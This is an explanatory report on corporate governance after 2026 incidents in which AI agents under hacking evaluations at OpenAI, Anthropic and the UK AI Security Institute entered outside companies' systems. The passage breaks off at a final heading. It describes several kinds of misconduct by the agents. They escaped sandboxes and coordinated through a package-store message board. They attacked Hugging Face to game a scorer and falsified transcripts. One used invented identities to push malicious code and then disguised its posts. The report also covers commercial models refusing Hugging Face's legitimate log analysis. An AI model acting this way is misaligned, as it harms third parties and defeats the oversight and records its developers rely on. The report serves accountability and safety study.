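# How AI labs are governed when a model acts without authority against another company

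## What does it mean for an AI model to act without authority against another company?

During 2026, AI models under test at several frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models) entered the computer systems of outside companies that had not agreed to take part. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), published by TIME, describes the best documented case, in which models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. How the models got in is an engineering question, but these incidents are equally a matter of corporate governance, the arrangements that determine who in a company may make a decision, who must be told about it and who is accountable for the result.

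### Agents, evaluations and sandboxes

An agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to carry out a task over many steps. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text and waits for the user, an agent runs a command, reads the output and picks the next command, perhaps thousands of times, usually without anyone approving each one. Whoever sets the task specifies the goal and lets the agent decide how to reach it.

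An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves. Developers use evaluations to decide, among other things, how much protection a model needs before release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on the most serious risks, staff test models for dangerous abilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and speeding up AI research.

In a hypothetical case, a developer gives an agent forty security puzzles and a point for each one it solves. The puzzles come from a public collection, and a small hosting firm in another country stores a copy of the answers for a customer. Stuck on puzzle nineteen, the agent searches for the answers, finds the firm's server, gets past the login and copies the file, which raises its score. The agent does this without being asked to by anyone at the developer, and the hosting firm has never heard of the test.

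Developers train the models they release to refuse many requests to break into computer systems, but they often remove these protections when testing capability, so the agent may not stop at the login page. A model that refuses the first puzzle scores zero even if it has the skill to solve it, and a criminal who got around the refusals could still use that skill. OpenAI's framework therefore calls for testing a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, with the strongest settings and the best supporting software available. Even then, the company treats the score as a lower bound, since outsiders may later get more out of the model than its own testers did. In its technical report on the July incident, OpenAI said it had disabled certain safeguards because it wanted results that reflected the models' true capabilities.

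Removing the refusals makes developers rely more on the sandbox, the computing environment that should keep an agent's actions away from other systems. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to show how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union, states that OpenAI runs models in sandboxes and restricts their outbound connections by default. Some connections may still be open, because an agent may need software packages, files and somewhere to put its results, and each of these connections is a possible way out of the sandbox.

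EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that by November OpenAI had concluded that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models. The story is based on OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes sandboxing as one measure alongside model alignment, safeguards that block actions, and monitoring.

### Three ways authority can fail

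An agent's action is unauthorised if neither the developer nor the owner of the affected system permitted it. The two permissions are not interchangeable, because a developer can tell its agent to attack a server, but only the server's owner can consent to the attack. The definition does not depend on anything inside the model, so people can agree that nobody gave permission while disagreeing about whether the model was misaligned, meaning that it pursued aims or methods its developer did not intend.

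The puzzle agent could have reached the hosting firm by three different routes.

**It exceeds its instructions.** The developer has given the agent internet access so that it can read software manuals, and the agent uses that access to enter the firm's server. The limit on how the agent could use that access existed only in the wording of the task, or in what the person who wrote the task assumed.

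**The agent breaches its sandbox.** The developer has built the sandbox to keep the agent off the internet, but the agent finds a weakness and gets out. According to OpenAI's report, the July incident was this kind of breach, because the company's models circumvented the controls that should have isolated them.

The boundary may be missing because someone set up the test wrongly and left the internet connection open. The instructions may even assure the agent that every machine it can reach is part of the exercise. In that case, people gave the agent false information, and it may be doing roughly what they told it to do.

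Real incidents can involve more than one of these, since an agent that breaks out of a sandbox has normally gone beyond its instructions too. Distinguishing them is still useful because it helps an investigator decide whether to look at whoever wrote the task, the engineers who built the sandbox, or whoever should have checked the set-up before the run. It also affects how much blame belongs to the model. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam whose remarks to AP News appear in Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI escapes the sandbox* (2026), objected to talk of a rogue AI because, he said, the system had followed its instructions. That description fits a configuration error better than it fits the July incident, in which, by OpenAI's account, the models got around controls and did things the company had not intended. Cools also said, "It is a human decision to switch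 off specific safeguards," which applies to any test run without the usual protections.

### The company that never agreed

The hosting firm is a third party, a person or company outside the developer that did not agree to be part of the test. Companies often hire security testers to attack their systems, under a contract that lists which machines the testers may touch and what hours they may work, and that usually settles who pays if something breaks. The hosting firm has no such contract. It may have one with the developer as a customer or supplier, but nobody wrote that contract with an escaped agent in mind.

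The firm also could not ask for a tighter sandbox or a different date. The developer gets the whole benefit of the test while the firm bears part of the cost, so the developer's managers have less reason to spend money on containment than if they bore every loss themselves. Economists call this kind of cost an externality, and the usual remedies are liability, regulation or an agreement made beforehand. The two companies cannot make such an agreement when neither knows that the other will be involved.

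To the hosting firm, an escaped agent looks like a criminal intruder. Booth reported that Hugging Face went to the local police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. Until the developer tells the victim that its model was responsible, the victim has to plan for a criminal who may sell the data or come back.

Developers' written risk policies concentrate on much larger harms. The *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe harm" as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The *Frontier Governance Framework* has a lower threshold, covering risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses from one incident. A copied answer file falls far below both thresholds. OpenAI does list, under "loss of control", autonomous conduct that would amount to theft or extortion if a human did it, and it keeps a separate incident response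 plan with a broader scope. Its policies therefore do address harms like the one to the hosting firm. But the thresholds that trigger the heaviest scrutiny are set for catastrophes, and a developer could stay well below them while its agents did real damage to a small business.

### The layers of control inside a developer

The research team chooses the puzzles, the model version and the connections that the sandbox allows, and its members are most likely to recognise strange behaviour in the logs. They also want the test's result, often by a deadline.

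Security responders watch for intrusions and investigate alarms at all hours, so they are the people available if the puzzle agent gets out at two o'clock on a Saturday morning. It then matters whether they may halt an experiment that belongs to another team. A decision right is a written rule on who may stop, continue or restart an activity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August after the incident, contains one. When monitoring software flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

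The next body is an internal safety group, if the developer has one. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews test results, judges whether safeguards are sufficient and makes recommendations. Executives appoint its members for one-year terms and can make decisions without it. Its review also comes late for the cases discussed here, because the group ordinarily reads a report of the results after the evaluations have run.

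Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the chief executive or someone they designate makes every final decision, including whether to accept any risk that remains after safeguards. The framework's current text dates from April 2025, and OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise it.

The board of directors is at the top and works partly through committees. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports from executives, and the board can reverse executives' decisions. These powers are strong, but directors seldom see a test themselves. Delaware law gives them a duty to oversee the company, but they depend on escalation, in which someone further down passes a warning up to a person with the authority to act on it. In the puzzle case, a responder on the night shift would have to pass the warning up through at least two layers of management before it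 reached a director, and any of those people could decide in good faith that it was not worth passing on.

### The three lines of defence

Many banks and airlines divide responsibility for risk using a scheme called the three lines of defence. The people who take a risk manage it day to day, other staff advise and challenge them, and internal auditors check the work of both groups. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Jonas Schuett (2022) worked out which jobs at an AI company would correspond to each line. The last column below applies his scheme to the puzzle test.

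| Line | Task | Who would fill it at an AI company | In the puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Does the work and manages its risks | Research leads and product managers, up to the executives responsible for research or products | Sets up the sandbox and answers for it |
| Second | Supports, monitors and challenges the first line | Risk, legal and compliance staff, with a chief risk officer | Asks whether this sandbox is strong enough for a model without refusals |
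| Third | Gives the board an independent view of the other two | Internal audit | Finds out whether anybody asked that question, and tells the board |

Internal audit here means a specific department that is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board, as Schuett (2023) explains in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*. Outside directors work part-time and get most of their information from the executives they are supposed to supervise, so they need someone inside the company who does not answer to those executives.

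The scheme is mainly useful for finding gaps. Schuett describes several ways a risk can go unmanaged: nobody has the job, two teams each believe the other has it, or the person who has it lacks the time, information or expertise. To take the puzzle test as an example, the research team assumes that security staff have checked the sandbox, and security staff assume that the researchers would have asked for a check if they had turned the refusals off.

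*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between audits of the model itself, of the systems around it (access controls, logging, incident response) and of governance (decision rights and escalation). Model audits give the most direct evidence of danger, but they cost the most and go out of date fastest. Governance audits are cheaper and stay useful longer, because reporting lines change more slowly than models do.

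Before the incidents, few AI companies' published policies included much of this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, and eight scored zero on having an executive risk officer. OpenAI scored 90% for its advisory group, which is one element of the second line. Anthropic had the only detailed equivalent of a risk officer, its Responsible Scaling Officer, but the researchers could not tell whether that person makes the decisions or challenges them. The scores rate only published policies, and a company may do more or less than it publishes.

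Having all three lines in place would not necessarily have kept a company's agents within its own systems. Schuett found no high-quality studies of whether the scheme reduces risk, despite its popularity. The evidence he did find covered only internal audit, and some of it is thin, such as a survey of 37 chief audit executives in Germany. Critics say that several layers of responsibility can leave nobody feeling responsible, and that the second line sees only what the first line chooses to show it. The second criticism applies especially to AI developers, where the few people able to interpret an agent's logs may well be the ones running the test.

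### Technical failure and governance failure

Steven Wolfe-Pereira, who runs an AI governance network called Alpha, wrote of the July incident that for a board "these are governance failures" and more than technical missteps. He has a professional interest in that reading, and a break-in alone does not prove it, because a sandbox can fail through a flaw that no competent person would have found. Showing a governance failure requires examining what people did as well as how the system failed.

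When an agent acts without authority, its actions are a technical failure, and there is also a governance failure if people with authority did not know, decide or disclose what they should have. Two developers could run the same puzzle test and lose control of the same agent in the same minute, but only one of them might have a governance failure. At the first, a named manager had approved removing the agent's refusals after someone tested the sandbox, the night shift stopped the run within the hour, and someone phoned the hosting firm by breakfast. At the second, no one could later say who had approved the test, the alarm sat in a queue until Monday, and the hosting firm had to work out what had happened from its own logs.

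## What happened between OpenAI and Hugging Face, and when did OpenAI know?

OpenAI discovered on 20 July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The agents had first entered Hugging Face's production systems, which run its live service, on 11 July. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. An internal team at OpenAI had noticed around 26 May, 46 days before the first compromise, that agents were getting onto the internet when they should not. On 27 June, OpenAI security staff investigated an alert about related activity and advised that the test could continue.

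The fullest chronology is in the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. The report is OpenAI's account of its own conduct, but the security firm CrowdStrike helped validate key findings, and Hugging Face reconstructed the July attack from logs it recovered itself.

### May: agents start leaving messages

Many of OpenAI's agents had no internet access during training and testing, but they could install software from Artifactory, a package store made by JFrog. OpenAI ran a copy of it on its own servers. The agents shared one login, so one agent could save a file in Artifactory and another could find it.

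On 8 May OpenAI gave an agent in training a spreadsheet task that was unintentionally impossible, because it depended on Google Drive files the agent could not open. The agent tried to reach the internet through the package store and failed, but the attempt left a file in the store. On 12 May another agent left a note there asking any agent that had a protein database file it needed to upload it. This was the first message between agents. Starting the next day, other agents found such notes and added their own, and the store became what OpenAI calls a message board.

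OpenAI does not mention anyone seeing the 12 May note at the time. On 26 May agents managed to reach the internet through the package store, and around then an internal team saw an agent using the message board and instances of disallowed internet access. The company has not identified the team or explained what it did with the information, and training continued. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which is based on a talk OpenAI staff gave at the Black Hat security conference, reports that OpenAI started training a new, "highly persistent" model on 11 June. That model had access to the same store and to the messages earlier agents had left in it, and it later drove most of the attack.

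Agents had also begun to use other people's Hugging Face accounts. On 13 May, one agent searched for a file using a Hugging Face user's access token, which works like a password and which someone had already exposed in public. On 26 May, other agents used six such tokens to create a repository and run a small application on Hugging Face. OpenAI has no evidence that this activity is connected to the July attack, but agents were already acting without authority on Hugging Face more than six weeks before it.

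### 27 June: on-call staff let the run continue

By late June OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether an agent can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. On 26 June agents in one of these runs gained administrator control of the package store. The next day, a Saturday, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to agents scanning its research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the package store as an improvised message board and to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

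This was the point before the break-in when OpenAI could most easily have decided differently, because staff had an accurate description of the problem and considered stopping. OpenAI gives no reasons for the advice and does not say who received it. The staff may have expected a hacking test to set off security alarms, which would make any single alarm look less serious. They also seem to have had incomplete information, since OpenAI says it did not discover until 5 July that agents had become administrators.

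### 4 to 7 July: an outage, repairs and a restart

The agents carried on for another week, until their traffic overloaded the package store and it went down late on 4 July. During the recovery the next day, responders opened a security incident. They found altered settings, an administrator account that no employee had created, and extra software that let agents run commands on the store. They took the store offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Over 5 and 6 July OpenAI rebuilt the store, removed the shared login from new work and blocked the route agents had used to become administrators. It also reported the flaw to JFrog. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July.

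The people in charge of this response therefore knew that agents had taken over an internal service. According to OpenAI, they did not know about the message board or understand what the communication between agents meant. But an internal team had seen the board in May, and on-call responders had described it eight days earlier.

Press reports of the Black Hat talk, however, suggest that OpenAI knew about the messages when it cleared the message board. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) says OpenAI cleared the board and then resumed, believing it had fixed the problem. Forlini's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) likewise says the company discovered the messages in early July. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the summary that accompanied the technical report, describes the clearing of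 the board as a side effect of rebuilding the store. If staff knowingly deleted the messages, whoever approved the restart could have known that agents in separate tests were cooperating. In OpenAI's later account, that person thought the company had repaired some software.

OpenAI chose to restart the tests after about two days, with the package store still connected and the models' usual safeguards still reduced. It could have kept the tests off until it understood why agents had attacked the store, or run them without connecting to the store.

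### 8 to 13 July: the attack on Hugging Face

Agents were back on the internet within minutes of midnight UTC on 8 July. By that afternoon they had set up a new message board by a different method. On 9 July they took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base outside OpenAI. On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them for the other agents.

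An agent first compromised Hugging Face's production systems early on Saturday 11 July, when one of the company's servers returned confidential credentials to it. That afternoon, agents began running their own commands there. In under 13 hours they went from one server process to administrator-level access across several groups of servers.

Accounts of the attack's start vary by two days because some include the preparation. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's timeline, which covers about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July, some of them on the outside base. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, told Reuters that the hack began on 11 July, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*. OpenAI gives the same date for the start of the attack on the production systems.

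OpenAI reports no alert during these days and no decision by anyone at the company. It already had software that checked models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run it on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the version it uses now would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. The attack ended because Hugging Face responded and because many agents' runs terminated on 12 July, for reasons that outside investigators could not determine.

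### What the agents were trying to do

METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep them under control, examined the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's invitation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, focused on the agents' activity from 7 to 13 July. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts, each recording a single agent's actions and written reasoning, and a copy of the main message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files.

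OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them communicated on the board, and about 700 of those took part in the attack. More than 50 agents found the board within a few hours of its first message. By the afternoon of 11 July, the great majority of the agents then using it had joined the attack, and roughly 60% of what they posted was about the attack. These figures are estimates. The data missed a small fraction of the activity, and the transcripts were so long that the three researchers delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

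Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how ExploitGym's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Each ExploitGym task asks the agent to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the hack succeeded. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without doing the hack. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check how they had got the flag. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not include that check, so the agents could have submitted the flags they already had, and the break-in did not improve their scores.

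Hugging Face inferred from the commands it recovered that the agents wanted to steal the solutions, and OpenAI gave much the same explanation in July. METR and Redwood could read the agents' reasoning, so their account deserves more weight on this point. In its August summary, OpenAI also accepts that most of the agents already had their flags, though the technical report published with it still describes an attempt to find or steal solutions.

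Impossible or nearly impossible tasks had a large part in this. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. ExploitGym's creators had suggested that a fraction of their tasks might be impossible, though a task that no model has solved may still have a solution. OpenAI also allowed some agents far more reasoning than its customers get, and the agents that reasoned longest were more likely to end up on the board. People chose the tasks and set the limit on reasoning effort before the run began.

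Some of the agents recognised that they had no permission. One wrote in its reasoning, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm," and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and went ahead, although no human had authorised anything. Other agents declined to take part, including one that called the activity "clearly unethical".

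The agents also tried to falsify records of what they had done, mainly to deceive the scorer. Wijk and colleagues found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, where the command shown was not the command that ran. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements may be compatible if those logs are separate from the transcripts the researchers read. But a company that relies on such records to reconstruct an incident has to know which of them an agent can alter.

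### The harm to Hugging Face and others

The attack caused a serious breach of Hugging Face's internal systems and a limited breach of its customers' data. The table shows the extent of the damage as the affected companies and OpenAI have described it.

| Whose systems | What the agents did | What they did not affect |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Ran code on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one machine, collected credentials and downloaded four private code repositories | Published software packages, and customers' public models and applications |
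| A customer of Modal | Took over an application and used it as a base for the attack | Modal's own platform |
| A user of a service OpenAI calls Organization 1 | Used the account to store data, credentials and attack tools | The service's other data and systems, as far as OpenAI could find |
| Holders of two further accounts on other services | Gained read-only access | The attack on Hugging Face, which made no use of these accounts |
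| OpenAI | Gained administrator control of a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets | Customer data and the operation of its products |

According to the Hugging Face timeline that Schneier quotes, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to relate to ExploitGym or to CyberGym, a similar test. The only customer records they read were operational data about searches. They also collected credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts, databases, code and staff messaging system. An agent used one of these credentials to alter a private code repository and propose a change, but the change never went into the product.

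Agents also copied some of the private material into public places. They encrypted at least some of it first, including a 16-megabyte archive of test material. But OpenAI describes one agent that copied a small number of rows from a private dataset into a public one, where anyone who found them could have read them.

The number of other known victims grew after the first announcement. On 28 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more during other evaluations. Two of the four appear to be the Modal customer's account and the account on Organization 1. Early reports that Modal itself had been hacked were wrong, as Forlini (2026) explained in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* after Hugging Face corrected its description of the incident. The agents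 had entered through an application that Modal's customer had left open to the internet. They also used public web tools, such as sites for sharing text and taking screenshots, without breaking into them.

Hugging Face also had to respond to an unknown attacker. It rebuilt servers, replaced credentials, brought in forensic specialists and went to law enforcement. It advised all its users to replace their access tokens. When its staff asked commercial AI models to help analyse the attack, the models refused much of the work because the logs contained real attack commands. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own machines.

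### 16 to 21 July: OpenAI finds out

On Thursday 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous agent system had entered part of the company's production infrastructure. When it published the disclosure, Hugging Face knew how the intruder had got in and what it had touched, but not whose agents they were or which model they used.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI says nobody at the company had yet connected the announcement with the agents that responders had found controlling its package store on 5 July.

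OpenAI was still running the tests, and from 13 July agents had turned back to its internal networks. At 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July (just after 5 a.m. in San Francisco), a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in accounts connected to the package store. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and began stopping the active runs at 17:37 UTC, about five and a half hours after the alert. In that time, agents read the 956 secrets, which included credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool, and took full control of one of the machines that ran the package store. OpenAI later adopted the 30-minute rule to shorten delays like this.

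OpenAI connected the alert to the attack on Hugging Face only after the two companies exchanged information. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on Organization 1's service, and they contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because its attacker had taken the same ones. Its own investigation had also found the address of OpenAI's package store and the same Organization 1 account.

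OpenAI publicly admitted its models' involvement on 21 July, one day after finding the link. In the announcement, it called the findings preliminary and said it was regularly briefing its board's Safety and Security Committee on the restrictions it was imposing (OpenAI, 2026).

### 20 to 29 July: OpenAI locks down the models

Early on 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. Later that day, OpenAI blocked all runs of ExploitGym, initially denied all outbound network access from the agents' environment, and cut that environment off from the package store.

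OpenAI took longer to deal with the models, needing ten days from its own alert to find and stop everything it wanted stopped. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind the attack, and OpenAI had locked down the models' weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model involved and of models derived from it. On 28 July OpenAI told the public that it had deactivated and encrypted the main model. A day later staff shut down one more little-used saved version from the same family.

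The lockdown also affected work unrelated to the attack. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reports that chief executive Sam Altman said in a podcast released on 28 July that the attack had forced OpenAI to pause model training. The company's largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold when it published its findings in late August.

### Conflicting accounts of when OpenAI knew

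On 24 July, Reuters gave the first detailed account of when OpenAI knew. In CTech's version of the story, two people familiar with the matter said OpenAI realised its agent was responsible only after Hugging Face's post of 16 July, and staff found clues in internal logs over the weekend of 18 and 19 July. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the reporting contained "several inaccuracies" but, according to the copy of the story on the link blog skybrian, did not respond when asked to describe them. OpenAI's own report a month later agreed with the main point, placing the alert on 19 July and the link to Hugging Face on 20 July.

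The companies' accounts differ more clearly on their first contact. Wolf and three other people told Reuters that the companies did not communicate until 20 July, while OpenAI says it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July. Both could be right if the earlier contact was a routine customer enquiry that never reached the people running Hugging Face's response. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026) dates "official communication" to around 20 July, which would fit that explanation. Neither account suggests that OpenAI knew on 17 July that it was responsible.

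Hugging Face found and contained the attack on its systems days before OpenAI's security team discovered anomalous activity on OpenAI's own network on 19 July. OpenAI needed information from Hugging Face to recognise the two as one incident. OpenAI's first public statement said its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally, which was true of its own network but could make its role in detecting the incident look better than it was.

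News reports often put the delay at about a week. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, wrote that OpenAI did not know of the breach until a week after it happened, which is right if the count starts when the attack ended on 13 July. Reuters' sources said at least a week passed between the first signs of troubling behaviour and OpenAI's realisation. According to the technical report, that interval was about 55 days, from the disallowed internet access that a team saw around 26 May to the discovery on 20 July.

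A director who asked OpenAI's managers when the company knew could have received several honest answers. Some employees knew in late May that agents were communicating and getting onto the internet, on-call responders knew on 27 June that agents were moving through the network, and incident leaders knew on 5 July that agents had taken over an internal service. On the available evidence, nobody at OpenAI knew before 20 July that the agents had attacked Hugging Face. The earlier facts showed that the sandbox was failing, though not that Hugging Face would be the victim.

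In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In its summary of the same date, it wrote "should" instead of "could". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported more bluntly that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

Neither document names the people who saw the signals or gives the date when Altman or any director first heard of the message board or the package store incident. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a September *New York Times* report that two employees had warned top executives months earlier about poor monitoring of models during tests. That warning concerned a general weakness, so it does not establish that executives knew what the agents were doing in May or June.

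## Have other AI developers had incidents of the same kind?

At least three other frontier developers have had incidents of the same kind. Anthropic, Meta and Google each confirmed between July and September 2026 that their models had entered outside companies' systems during tests. In August the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, reported that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had targeted real people during a test AISI was running. Several of these incidents happened before the attack on Hugging Face but became public only after it.

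### Anthropic's four incidents

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. By 24 July it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. It contacted the affected companies on 27 July and published its account on 30 July.

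Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January 2026, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on 9 September. Staff had found it in August, while collecting material for METR, among transcripts that the first search had overlooked. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking, and found nothing else as serious.

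All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent must retrieve a hidden piece of data from a target machine. The same outside firm, Irregular, had built the test environments. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, and said neither company had noticed the error until the July review. The prompts also set no limits on where the models could look for the data.

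In July, Anthropic considered the incident involving its model Claude Opus 4.7 the most damaging. The fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. In four runs, the model could not reach the simulated target and attacked the real company instead. It took credentials and entered a database with several hundred rows of live data. The September assessment adds that the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The July post did not mention any deletion.

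By September, Anthropic was more concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which had published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public store for Python software. The package ran on 15 real systems in the hour or so before PyPI's automatic checks removed it. One of those systems belonged to a security company that routinely scans new packages for malware and had no connection to the exercise. The agent used credentials from that system to get into the company's database.

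An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application and stopped after identifying the company as real. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

Neither of the two companies that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed the intrusion. By September, Anthropic had notified everyone affected. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) noted that Anthropic did not name the three organisations in its first disclosure. Outsiders could compare OpenAI's account with Hugging Face's logs, but for these incidents they have had to rely mostly on Anthropic's own account.

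### How Anthropic's judgement changed

In July, Anthropic initially described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. The models had been told that everything around them was simulated, and the company thought they had "arguably reasonably" believed it. By the end of August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it blamed both its operational security and the models. In September it withdrew the July explanation and conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on their written reasoning.

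The September assessment identifies two forms of misalignment. Anthropic calls one "biased reasoning", meaning that the models interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and the other "recklessness", a willingness to do harm to finish a task.

The main evidence comes from replaying the Mythos 5 run from chosen points with altered information. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but barely changed what it did, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise a real system when Anthropic showed them individual pieces of output from the run without the earlier context.

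In a simulated version of such a test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so roughly 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so their rate may differ on real systems.

The July post also listed four differences from OpenAI's case: Anthropic had found the incidents itself, the internet connection was already open, the failure was mainly operational, and the newest model had stopped on its own. Six weeks later, the first two still held, but Anthropic had dropped the third. The fourth was in doubt because the newest model usually continued the attack when Anthropic replayed its run, so it may have stopped the first time by luck. A director who had read only the July post could reasonably have concluded that better network settings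 would solve most of the problem.

Anthropic still maintains that the models in these four incidents worked alone, kept to their assigned task and did not try to hide what they had done. It has given METR access to staff and transcripts so that METR can investigate independently.

### The UK government's test

AISI's agents began acting against outsiders on 25 July, two days after Anthropic halted its own hacking tests. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

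AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, partly so that agents could download tools, and no agent broke out of a sandbox. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking and had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It invented several people to press the maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm. One agent left public messages for other agents taking the same test, and later agents reused its accounts. TechSpot's *Anthropic AI went rogue during a cyber test* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol broke into a GitHub account that another agent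 had created.

On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. They stopped every run within about an hour of the alert. The alert came from general security monitoring, because AISI had nothing designed to watch the evaluation as it ran.

AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis on 23 October, and the two largely agree on what happened. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unauthorised actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs. It adds that open internet access was then standard in AISI's hacking tests but no longer is. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reported that Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". Anthropic did not use the test's design to excuse the model.

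*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, a 2026 paper for AISI by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, tested whether the model had mistaken a real person for part of the exercise. Agents on long tasks periodically summarise their work and continue from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious submission, added information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test, and let the model continue in a simulation. With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said when asked that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. It still attacked in every trial, even with 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 trials.

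Mythos 5 was the worst of the group, but five other models, two of them from OpenAI, also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause real harm. The size of the gap between what the models said and what they did depended partly on how the researchers worded the question.

Newer models attacked less, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is because of better training or because the models knew they were being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues think this awareness may explain part of the improvement in Anthropic's Opus 5.5. Anthropic's September assessment had favoured changes in training as the reason its newer models reasoned with less bias. If AISI is right that awareness played a part, a good test result gives the executives who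 approve a release less assurance than it seems to.

### Who governs a test that someone else runs?

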